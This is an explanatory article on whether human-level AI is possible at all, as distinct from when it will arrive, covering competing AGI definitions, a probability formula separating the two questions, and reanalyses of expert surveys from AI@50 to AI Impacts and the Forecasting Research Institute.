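# Can human-level AI be built at all? How surveys and arguments about possibility differ from forecasts of timing

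## How does asking whether AGI can be built differ from asking when?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches human ability across the full range of cognitive tasks. Some writers use "human-level AI" or "strong AI" to mean roughly the same thing. Most public argument about AGI is about when it will arrive. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters name a year or give a probability for each of several years. A smaller literature is about whether anyone could build such a system, at any date and by any method. People easily confuse the two questions, because someone who thinks AGI is impossible and someone who thinks it is two centuries away will both answer "no" when asked whether it will exist by 2050.

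A forecast of when AGI will arrive and an argument that it never will both appeared in October 2026. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He had said five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030 in May 2026. His date has changed, but each time he has assumed that AGI will come. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) argues that no machine will ever achieve it. Because this claim has no date, AGI in the year 3000 would refute it as fully as AGI in 2028. If 2029 passes without AGI, Hassabis will have been wrong about the date, but that won't show that AGI is impossible.

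### How the definition changes the answer

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg coined the term "AGI" in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that a writer named Gubrud had already used it. Definitions have multiplied since, and whether AGI is possible depends a good deal on the definition.

Under the loosest definitions, AGI already exists. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who argued with Peter Norvig of Stanford in 2023 that language models had reached AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of intelligence separately. On his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate. Anyone who accepts this view must also accept that AGI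 can be built, since it already has been. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said something similar. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, which makes it hard to tell what their statements would settle.

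*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides human cognition into ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a tenth of the total score. By its count, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The definition excludes motor skills, touch, and the pooled expertise of all educated people, which no single adult has. Many people meet this standard, so some physical systems can meet it. This narrows the question of possibility, which is still open, to whether a machine designed by humans can meet it too.

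The most demanding definition, by Legg and Marcus Hutter, measures intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals across all computable environments. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, rate it "not feasible" because a system with finite resources has to spread them over an unlimited range of tasks, so the share for each task shrinks towards nothing. They appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no single learning algorithm works best on every problem. The objection seems right, but it applies to humans as much as to machines. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, noted that a similar earlier argument by Bruce Edmonds seems at first to rule out AI altogether, but still allows for a program that outperforms every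 human in every situation a human will ever meet. Even a sound proof that universal intelligence is impossible would therefore not show that human-level AGI is impossible.

Goldfeder and colleagues also criticize the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but for a different reason. They argue that human cognition is not really general, so the word "general" is a misnomer. Someone can fully accept this objection to the name and still expect machines to match a well-educated adult.

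Other definitions look to the economy. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that the term has no precise meaning, and they cite OpenAI's charter, where AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A survey of 2026 used a much more exact version. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

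- it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks of that job
- it costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

No human meets the first condition, because nobody is at once a better lawyer, actuary and translator than nine in ten of the people who do those jobs. The existence of humans is therefore weaker evidence that this kind of AGI is possible than it is for the kind Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The second condition makes price part of the definition, so a machine that did all this work superbly but cost ten times the human wage would not count as AGI.

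Such details can change a forecast by a large factor. In the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, a group of superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting events) gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 when the term meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. They gave 3.8% when the milestone was a year in which world output rose more than 15% above its previous peak. Both numbers come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. The lower number doesn't necessarily reflect more doubt about what machines can do, since an economy may be slow to use a machine that works.

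All these definitions judge a system by what it does, but some philosophers care about whether it understands. John Searle used his Chinese room thought experiment in 1980 to argue that a program could behave exactly like a person who understands Chinese and still understand nothing. As Armstrong and colleagues stress, Searle put no limit on how well such a program could perform. Someone may therefore agree with him entirely and still expect AGI, defined by performance, within the decade.

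### Six claims in one word

Even when people agree on a definition of AGI, "AGI is possible" can mean at least six different claims. Each claim below is followed by a sentence that a person could assert while denying the next claim.

1. AGI is logically possible: its description contains no contradiction. "There is nothing incoherent in the idea of a machine that thinks as well as we do, but the laws of physics do not allow one."
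2. AGI is physically possible: the laws of nature permit it. "A computer could in principle do whatever a brain does, but finding the right program would take more computation than any real computer could perform."
3. AGI is computationally tractable: a realistic computer could find and run the program in a realistic time. "A search for the program could succeed, but the ways of training AI that we have now will not find it."
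4. AGI is reachable by present methods. "Today's methods would get there with a million times more computing power, and nobody will ever be able to pay for that."
5. AGI is affordable: someone could pay for its development and use. "A rich company or state could pay for AGI, but the world will choose not to have it."
6. Someone will build AGI. "It will come one day, but not in this century."

The last of these sentences contradicts a claim about timing. "Possible in principle" covers the first two claims, and "practically feasible" means that people could obtain the resources and methods AGI would require.

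Disputes concern different items on this list. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that it is useful to think of human cognition as computation. They offer a proof that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow too fast with the size of the task for any real computer. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) disputes that proof, and neither side needs to take a view on whether physics forbids a thinking machine.

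Landgrebe and Smith's position is harder to classify. They argue that AGI is not practically feasible because nobody can obtain the equations and starting conditions needed to model a complex system such as a brain, which leaves no mathematical model to put in the computer. They do not claim that the system's behaviour would be uncomputable if these were known. They add that their argument has nothing to do with computing speed or hardware, so it is not a claim about tractability in the usual sense. It also covers every method that anyone might ever devise, not just present ones.

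Some of the six claims can be true even if the one before is false. AGI will never be built if logic or physics rules it out, or if nobody can ever afford it. But it could still be built if present methods cannot produce it, because people invent new ones. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system, which is a strong claim about what is possible in principle. Yet he also holds, as Armstrong and colleagues report, that nobody can build AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology (the theory of knowledge). Hassabis thinks researchers must still solve continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning before AGI arrives, according to Tom's Guide, but he expects it in two or three years.

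People can easily slide from one of these claims to another without noticing. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI research of his day in a paper for the RAND Corporation. Armstrong and colleagues judge that he was strikingly right about the ambiguity of language, the importance of context and the disappointments that would follow early success. Those points concerned the methods of the time, but he also suggested that computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and that in the long run researchers would have to think about machines that were not digital. His evidence gave much less support to these broader claims than to his criticism of existing methods.

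### One formula for whether and when

A little probability theory keeps the two questions apart. Let q be the eventual probability, that is, the probability that anyone ever builds AGI, at any date. Let F(t) be the probability that AGI exists by date t on the assumption that it comes at some date. If AGI exists by date t then it has certainly come at some date, so the ordinary rule for multiplying probabilities gives

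P(AGI by t) = q × F(t).

F(t) rises from near zero towards one as t increases, so the product qF(t) rises towards q but never exceeds it. Asking whether AGI will ever exist means asking how large q is, while asking when it will arrive means asking how F(t) rises over time.

Suppose a forecaster is certain that AGI will come and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. She then reads an argument for impossibility and lowers q from 1 to 0.8, but doesn't change her view of when AGI would arrive if it comes at all. Her probability for 2040 falls to 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and her probabilities for all other dates fall by the same factor. The table shows this effect on an invented distribution of dates for four values of q. Its last column gives the unconditional median, which is the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing when the chance of "never" is included. The medians are estimated by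 linear interpolation between the dates.

| Eventual probability q | By 2035 | By 2040 | By 2060 | By 2100 | Unconditional median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% | 2040 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 76% | about 2050 |
| 0.6 | 15% | 30% | 45% | 57% | about 2077 |
| 0.4 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 38% | none |

The median is the date at which q × F(t) equals one half, so F(t) has to reach 1/(2q). If q is 0.8, that is 62.5%, which F(t) reaches later than it reaches 50%. If q is below one half, F(t) would have to exceed 100%, which is impossible, so there is no median. A person in the bottom row thinks that AGI will probably never exist, but she can consistently say that if it is ever built, there is a 50% chance it will be here by 2040. That date is her conditional median, and a reader who sees it without the condition will mistake her for an optimist.

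The formula also shows that a single forecast reveals little about whether someone's doubts concern possibility or timing. "40% by 2040" fits someone with q at 0.8 who thinks AGI would come fairly soon if at all, but it also fits someone who is sure of AGI and expects it a little later. Their forecasts diverge only at distant dates, where the first person's probability levels off at 80% and the second's keeps rising. Because q cancels out of the ratio between a person's probabilities for two dates, two people who differ only over possibility will agree that AGI is, say, half as likely by 2035 as by 2040. People who disagree about that ratio disagree about timing, whether or not they also disagree about possibility.

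In practice F rarely stays fixed. Someone who comes to doubt AGI because the problem looks harder than she had thought has a reason to lower q and a reason to move the dates back, and her probability for the near future should then fall by more than the factor in the table. An argument from pure logic is different. Either it succeeds and AGI never comes, or it fails and the dates stay where they were. (Years that pass without AGI also bear on q, which is a separate calculation.)

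The survey by the Forecasting Research Institute comes close to using this formula. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panel would agree that AGI exists, and then for the year in which this would happen if it happened. The median expert gave 80% to the first question. On the second, the experts gave a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier, 50% of 2050 or earlier and 75% of 2065 or earlier. Multiplying gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, though these figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate sets of answers. A straight line between the panel's dates puts the unconditional median near 2057. The institute's heading gives 2050 without stating the condition. The 80% is also only an approximation of q, because it excludes any arrival after 2100 and measures agreement among panelists, who might still dispute the label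 after the machine exists.

### Why "not by 2100" does not mean "impossible"

People may answer "no" to AGI by 2100 for different reasons. They may expect a large war to wreck the advanced chip industry, governments to impose a lasting ban on the research, or progress simply to be slow. Armstrong and colleagues make a related point about extrapolating past trends. They argue that steady growth in computing power depends on technological civilisation enduring, and perhaps on free markets as well, and that if AI is possible, accidental facts about a society could make it much easier or harder to reach.

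Even without a ban, firms may choose not to build AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that competition favours specialised systems, because a system that concentrates its resources on fewer tasks can usually do them better, and buyers pass over models that cost too much or perform too poorly in the areas that matter to them. If so, AGI might be possible and still never be built, because firms that could build it would have no reason to. The argument is not conclusive, since one general system may be cheaper to maintain than a thousand narrow ones.

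The probability of no AGI by 2100 therefore has two parts:

P(no AGI by 2100) = (1 − q) + q × (1 − F(2100)).

The probability of no AGI by a given date combines the chance that AGI is never built with the chance that it is built later. "Never" includes both the chance that AGI is not practically feasible and the chance that it is feasible but nobody builds it. Suppose a forecaster is 96% confident that AGI is feasible and about 94% confident that, if so, someone will eventually build it. Her probability that AGI is ever built, q, is then about 0.9. If she also thinks there is an 85% chance that AGI arrives by 2100, given that it is ever built, her probability of no AGI by 2100 is about 23.5%. Of that, 13.5 points come from the chance that AGI arrives after 2100, 6 from the chance that it is feasible but never built, and only 4 from the chance that it is not feasible. A survey that recorded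 only the 23.5% would be a poor guide to how seriously she takes the arguments that AGI is impossible.

Conversely, someone could be certain that AGI is feasible but put q close to zero because they expect a permanent worldwide ban.

### Four kinds of prediction and the evidence for each

The two questions need different kinds of evidence, which a classification by Armstrong and colleagues helps to sort. They count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including claims that something is impossible. In their example, the law of conservation of energy implies a prediction that every perpetual motion machine anyone makes will fail. They sort AI predictions into timelines, scenarios, plans, and "issues and metastatements", which covers philosophical claims and impossibility results.

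A timeline gives a date for a milestone, as Alan Turing did when he estimated how well machines would do by the year 2000 at passing for human in conversation. It can be judged by trends in computing, the forecaster's past record and, eventually, whether the milestone is reached by that date. The record is poor. Armstrong and colleagues examined 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave timelines. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the experts' predictions had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27, and over a third of all the predictions put AI between 15 and 25 years after the date of writing. One reason for the poor record is that forecasters of AGI get almost no feedback, and expert judgement is weak without it. Another is that managers can schedule sustained hard work fairly well, but goals that need a new idea are harder to date. Nobody can say when a mathematician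 will settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers, so any date for it is unreliable, but that doesn't make a proof impossible. Likewise, the failed dates for AGI are a reason to spread F over more years, but they are little evidence about q.

Scenarios are conditional claims, such as "if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow." Economic models and the history of earlier machines are relevant to judging such a claim. Evidence about whether AGI is possible is barely relevant, because someone who thinks such an AI will never be built can still agree that it would cause mass unemployment.

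A plan is a claim that a certain course of action would produce AI. One example is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and simulating the result on a computer. Researchers can test its steps one at a time, and Armstrong and colleagues single it out because it yields testable predictions for the near and medium term. A plan that worked would prove that AI is possible, while one that failed would show much less. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, contained a conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. It also contained a timetable, under which ten men could make a significant advance on language, abstraction or self-improvement in one summer. The organisers badly underestimated how hard the work would be, but their conjecture is still in dispute.

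Assessing impossibility claims, the fourth group, mostly means checking whether the premises are true, whether the conclusion follows, and which assumptions the author left unstated. One working AGI would refute such a claim, but observation can hardly confirm it, because a different machine might later succeed where today's machines fail. Landgrebe and Smith accept that this limit applies to their own thesis. They criticise the tests AI companies rely on because test questions leak into training data and some of the tests reject correct answers. But they write that flaws in particular tests are "contingent and particular" while their thesis is "modal and universal", and that such flaws do not supply an empirical case against the possibility of AGI.

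## What did researchers answer when they could say "never"?

Most surveys about AGI ask only when it will arrive. A few also let respondents answer "never" or give a probability that it would ever arrive. The share who answered "never" has ranged from 1% to 41%. Much of this spread comes from differences in the questions. The polls used different milestones, and in one of them a "never" answer didn't mean that the milestone itself would never be reached.

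### AI@50 and the word "every"

In July 2006, Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50, fifty years after the summer meeting there that launched the field of AI. Many prominent researchers attended, including veterans of the 1956 meeting, and over three days they voted on 39 multiple-choice questions. The organisers did not publish the results but gave them to the philosophers Müller and Bostrom, whose paper *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports the votes on three questions from the first day.

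One question was about when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 50 (41%) chose "never", another 50 chose "more than 50 years", and the other 23 expected it within 50 years. The other two questions were about when people would understand the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. On the brain's basic operations, or "mental steps", 19 of 89 voters (21%) chose "never". 15 of 110 (14%) chose "never" for its architecture, meaning how its control is organised.

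Part of the difference may come from who voted. Suppose the same 123 people were in the room throughout, so that 34 of them skipped the question on mental steps. If all 34 had answered "never" about intelligence, only 16 of the 50 people who gave that answer voted on mental steps, which received 19 "never" votes. Abstentions alone could therefore explain the fall from 41% to 21%, but not the fall to 14% on the architecture question. Only 13 people skipped that question, so at least 37 of the 50 voted on it, and at most 15 of them said "never" again. On that assumption, at least 22 people thought that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, yet expected that we would one day know enough about the brain's architecture to simulate human thought.

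These people were not necessarily confused. "Every other aspect" is a demanding standard, and anyone who thought machines would always fail at one thing had to answer "never". Trenchard More, who had been at the 1956 meeting, told the conference that machines were very unlikely ever to match the human imagination. A voter who agreed with him could answer "never" and still expect machines to do nearly all human work. Some voters may also have taken the question to be partly about consciousness, according to a suggestion by Luke Muehlhauser that appears in AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*. (AI Impacts is a research group that collects forecasts about AI and runs surveys of its own.)

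The questions about the brain were no better as tests of belief in AGI, because someone could think that we will never understand the brain and still expect engineers to build AGI without relying on neuroscience.

Muehlhauser also points out that many of the voters were probably students. Müller and Bostrom mention a group of graduate students funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and this funding brought several dozen students and postdoctoral researchers to the conference. Nobody knows how they voted. The 41% is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers believed in 2006, and even weaker evidence that two in five thought human-level AI impossible.

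When a poll does not record "never", we can't tell how many respondents would have given that answer. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists on how long it would take for computers to show intelligence at the level of an adult human. The five percentages Müller and Bostrom take from his graph, for periods from five years to more than fifty, add up to only 62%. The other 38% may have thought it would never happen or had no opinion.

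### Three boxes marked "never"

Müller and Bostrom ran a poll in 2012 and 2013. They invited about 550 people from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. They received 170 responses, counting a few people twice because they belonged to two groups.

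They avoided the term AGI, which they thought would link the poll to a particular camp, and asked instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is an easier standard than matching every aspect of human intelligence, and because it concerns only behaviour, doubts about machine consciousness don't affect the answer. Respondents had to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI would exist. For each probability, they could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

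| Probability of HLMI | Respondents who ticked "never" | Eventual probability (q) this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 (1.2%) | below 10% |
| 50% | 7 (4.1%) | below 50% |
| 90% | 28 (16.5%) | below 90% |

A tick in the bottom row means that the respondent's probability for HLMI would never reach 90%. Her eventual probability might be 5%, or it might be 89%, which would mean she thinks HLMI is very likely to come. The 16.5% of experts who ticked this row therefore did not necessarily think human-level AI was impossible.

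If everyone answered all three parts consistently, the three rows imply that 2 people put q below 10%, 5 put it between 10% and 50%, and 21 put it between 50% and 90%. The remaining 142, or 84%, put it at 90% or higher. Anyone who was sure that HLMI was impossible would have ticked "never" in all three parts, so at most two of the 170 held that view.

These values of q are conditional, because Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Respondents had to set aside the chance that a nuclear war, for example, would end AI research. Suppose a respondent gave HLMI a 92% chance if science continued, and also saw a 10% chance of a disaster that would permanently stop the research. She would name a year for the 90% mark, although her overall probability that HLMI ever comes would be only 0.9 × 92%, or about 83%. The condition is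 useful because it removes some reasons for answering "never" that have nothing to do with whether HLMI is feasible. It doesn't remove all of them, since a society could continue doing science and decide not to build HLMI.

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. The published medians are 2022 for the 10% mark, 2040 for the 50% mark and 2075 for the 90% mark. "Never" is in effect later than any date, so a median for the whole group should rank those answers last. At the 90% mark, only 142 people gave a date, so the published median falls between the 71st and 72nd answers. If all 170 people answered, the median for the whole group falls between the 85th and 86th answers, at about the 60th percentile of the people who gave a date.

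If the "never" answers are counted, the median year for a 90% chance of HLMI cannot be earlier than 2075. It may be a good deal later, because the late answers were widely spread (their mean was 2183). The correction is small for a 50% chance, where the median of all answers falls at about the 52nd percentile of the dates, so 2040 is probably close to right. The paper's summary that experts see a nine in ten chance of HLMI by 2075 is too optimistic for all respondents taken together.

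### The 17.8% who ticked "No method"

Another result from the same poll looks like much stronger evidence of disbelief. Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute the most to HLMI. Respondents could tick any number of 17 options, and 17.8% ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim".

That is about 30 people. If they had meant it literally, they should all have ticked "never" at the 10% mark a moment later, but only two people did. The other 28 or so must have either left that question blank or named a year by which HLMI had a 10% chance of existing. Some may have meant that no single method would be enough, or wanted to object to the list. Müller and Bostrom also found no relevant correlation between the approaches people ticked and the dates they gave, which is hard to explain if a sixth of the sample thought every approach was hopeless.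 The "never" boxes are the better guide to how many respondents doubted that HLMI would ever come.

### People who refused to answer

Both results depend on who took part, and Müller and Bostrom worried that people who think HLMI is unlikely or a confused idea would ignore the invitation. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had attacked AI research in 1965 and was a keynote speaker at one of the conferences they drew on, refused to take part. He replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

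To find out whether the majority who had not responded agreed with him, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them and pressed them by personal email. Three responded. Two of these expected HLMI earlier than the rest of their group did, while the third gave dates later than the group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for their worry but acknowledge that the sample is too small for a confident judgement.

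Nonresponse could have affected this result a lot, because about 380 invitations went unanswered. If one in five of those people would have ticked "never" at the 50% mark, the share for everyone invited would be about 15% instead of 4.1%. The sample may also have leaned towards people who believe human-level AI is possible. Among people who had attended the AGI conferences, 65% responded, compared with 29% of the most cited authors and 10% of the Greek association. The conference attendees supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and Müller and Bostrom describe them as committed to the view that AI research should return to the pursuit of general intelligence. As an estimate for the whole field, 4.1% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. However, the most cited authors were also optimistic, with median dates of 2050 for the 50% mark and 2070 for the 90% mark.

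### Superintelligence and the AAAI fellows

Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, got a much higher share of "never" answers in March 2016. On his behalf, the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, sent a single anonymous question to 193 of its fellows, researchers it has honoured for long and significant work. The question was when we would achieve superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said "never".

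Those 20 fellows were not asked about AGI. A researcher can expect machines to match people at every kind of mental work and still doubt that they will ever be much smarter than the smartest people. Many experts saw going beyond human level as a separate step. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to suppose that HLMI existed and estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within the next 30 years. The median among the most cited authors was only 50%.

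The fellows also had to give one answer each, apparently from a list of four, so their replies contain no probabilities. "More than 25 years" covers both 2042 and the year 3000. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has argued that advanced AI could threaten human existence, gave that answer, and so may a colleague who thought superintelligence would probably take a thousand years. Etzioni's 25% is the share of fellows who answered "never", so it doesn't show that they saw a 75% chance of superintelligence. His result is compatible with very different average probabilities of "never". If the 20 who said "never" were each 60% sure of it, and the other 60 each gave it a 5% chance, the average was about 19%. If the 20 were certain and the others each gave it a 45% chance, the average was about 59%.

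### What 80% before 2100 implies

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey in April and May 2026 asked for probabilities. The experts' median forecast was an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Their median year, if that happens, was 2050. The medians for the institute's superforecasters were 80% and 2047.

An expert who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, but the panel's median for 2050 isn't necessarily 40%. The 80% and the 2050 may come from different people, and the panel's median depends on which answers each expert gave together. The table shows two cases for an invented panel of three experts. The six answers are the same in both cases, but they are divided differently among the experts.

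| Expert | AGI before 2100 | Case 1: by 2050, if before 2100 | Case 1: by 2050 | Case 2: by 2050, if before 2100 | Case 2: by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 25% | 20% | 75% | 60% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 15% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 50% |

In both cases, the median answers are an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a 50% chance that, if it comes, it comes by 2050. Yet the median probability of AGI by 2050 is 20% in one case and 50% in the other. To get the right figure, the institute would have to multiply each expert's two answers and take the median of the products. With a large panel the result may well be near 40%, but the two published medians don't guarantee it.

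A more serious difficulty is that the experts were forecasting what their colleagues would say. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, describes the trouble this caused with an earlier question to the same panel, LEAP. The institute had asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and it first reported the answers as if they were the experts' own probabilities of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after the criticism. titotal gives the example of an expert who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of recognising rapid progress if it happens and a 20% chance of declaring it by mistake if it doesn't. Her probability that the panel will declare rapid progress is then about 36%, well above the 23% she gives to rapid progress itself.

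The AGI question of 2026 is better in one respect, since it asked for the probability of a majority verdict and not for a share of the votes. But it still mixes a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. Let p be an expert's own probability that AGI will exist before 2100. Let a be the chance that the panel agrees if AGI does exist, and b the chance that it agrees even though no system really meets the definition. The answer she should give is

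p × a + (1 − p) × b.

Suppose she answers 80%. Her own probability that AGI will be built this century could be higher or lower. If she thinks the panel would never declare AGI wrongly but has a 15% chance of refusing to recognise it, her probability is 94%. If she thinks the panel would certainly recognise AGI but has a 40% chance of declaring it even if it hasn't been built, her probability is 67%. The panel can also affect her dates. If she expects it to take five years to agree, an answer of 2050 means that she expects AGI itself in 2045.

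The institute asks for a forecast of the vote because it wants to check how accurate its forecasters are. People may still disagree in 2030, or in 2090, about whether AGI has arrived, but votes can be counted. The institute also argues that the whole panel's judgement deserves more trust than any one member's. titotal accepts that some questions should be scorable, but wants the institute to ask for the experts' own beliefs as well. That seems right, because a forecast of the vote can't replace the forecaster's opinion on a question as contested as whether a machine counts as AGI.

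### A survey that asked about possibility separately

None of these polls asked whether the milestone was possible. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) asked this about a different milestone, the creation of "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 people how likely it was that such minds are possible in principle, then how likely it was that anyone would ever create one, and then how likely this was to happen by each of several years.

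| Claim | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% | 86.4% |
| Someone will create one at some point | 73% | 70.7% |
| Someone will create one by 2100 | 65% | 62.6% |
| Someone will create one by 2050 | 50% | 48.8% |
| Someone will create one by 2040 | 40% | 39.8% |
| Someone will create one by 2030 | 20% | 25.5% |

On average, the participants gave a 37.4% chance that nobody will have created a digital mind by 2100. Little more than a third of that doubt concerns possibility. Of the 37.4 points, 13.6 come from the chance that digital minds are impossible, 15.7 from the chance that they are possible but nobody ever creates one, and 8.1 from the chance that the first one comes after 2100. This breakdown uses means because medians cannot safely be subtracted from one another, for the same reason that they cannot be multiplied. Means can be subtracted provided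 that the same people answered each question.

The means also show how much the conditional and unconditional medians can differ. If we draw straight lines between the survey's dates, the average probability that digital minds exist reaches 50% in about 2054. If we assume that they will be created at some point, it reaches 50% in about 2037.

Participants who questioned whether digital minds are possible wrote that experience might need a biological body, or that it might not be a matter of computation at all. Those who questioned whether anyone would create one mentioned regulation, a lack of incentive, and a decision not to on ethical grounds. In the comments on dates, the obstacle participants raised most often by far was a catastrophe happening first.

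At least one participant complained that "possible" could mean either logically or physically possible. Someone who sees no contradiction in a conscious computer but suspects that physics rules it out could answer 100% or 10%, depending on how she read the question. A future survey of AGI could easily avoid this ambiguity.

Two smaller design choices are worth copying. When Caviola and Saad asked how fast the population of digital minds would grow, some participants answered that it would never reach a given size. The researchers coded these answers as 10,000 years when calculating medians, so "never" counted as a very late date, whereas Müller and Bostrom had dropped such answers. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a related survey of AI researchers and the American public, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) told respondents before one set of questions that 0% meant certainty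 that an event "will never occur". Without such a note, some people use 0% to mean "very unlikely".

The figures deserve less weight than the method. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that study digital minds, and they warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find the idea plausible or important. The median probability of a digital mind by 2040 also varied by profession, from 50% among the AI research and policy experts to 15% among the professional forecasters, of whom there were only seven.

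Caviola and Saad also asked participants to guess their own professional group's median answer for 2040. The AI research and policy experts guessed 32% on average, which was 18 points too low. The forecasters guessed about 30%, twice the true figure. The philosophers and other academics were almost exactly right. These results bear on the dispute over the LEAP panel, because if experts can be this wrong about what their colleagues think now, their forecasts of how a panel will vote decades from now could be further off.

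The 90% is about subjective experience, not ability, so it doesn't estimate the probability that AGI is possible. Someone who believes that only living tissue can have experiences may put the chance of a digital mind near zero and still expect AGI within ten years. The participants distinguished between the two. Their median probability that the first digital mind would come before AGI was 27.5%, and one reason they gave for expecting AGI first was that a machine doesn't need experiences to do economically valuable work.

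## What do timeline forecasts assume about possibility?

Most of the dates in public discussion come from surveys, forecasting sites and models that estimate only when AGI will arrive. The people who run them have to decide how to handle the chance that it never will, and they often leave it out of the published result or treat it as a very late date.

Some of the best-known forecast dates come from AI Impacts, which has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the first, from 2016. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people and 2,778 replied. The fourth survey ran in December 2024, and its results came out only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio,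 AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for that survey, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

Respondents got one of two questions at random. One was about HLMI, which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a much higher standard than Müller and Bostrom's, which required only that machines do most professions at least as well as a typical human. The other question was about full automation of labour (FAOL), when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

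| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of FAOL | Years between the 50% dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | – | 2042 | – | 2098 | 56 |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues and the last from Portfolio, which gives only the dates for a 50% chance.

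### What respondents had to ignore

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" in both questions. Respondents therefore had to ignore the chance that firms would be slow to buy the machines, that customers would prefer human staff, or that the law would bar machines from certain jobs. They also had to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror. They still had to consider price, because the machines had to be cheaper than people.

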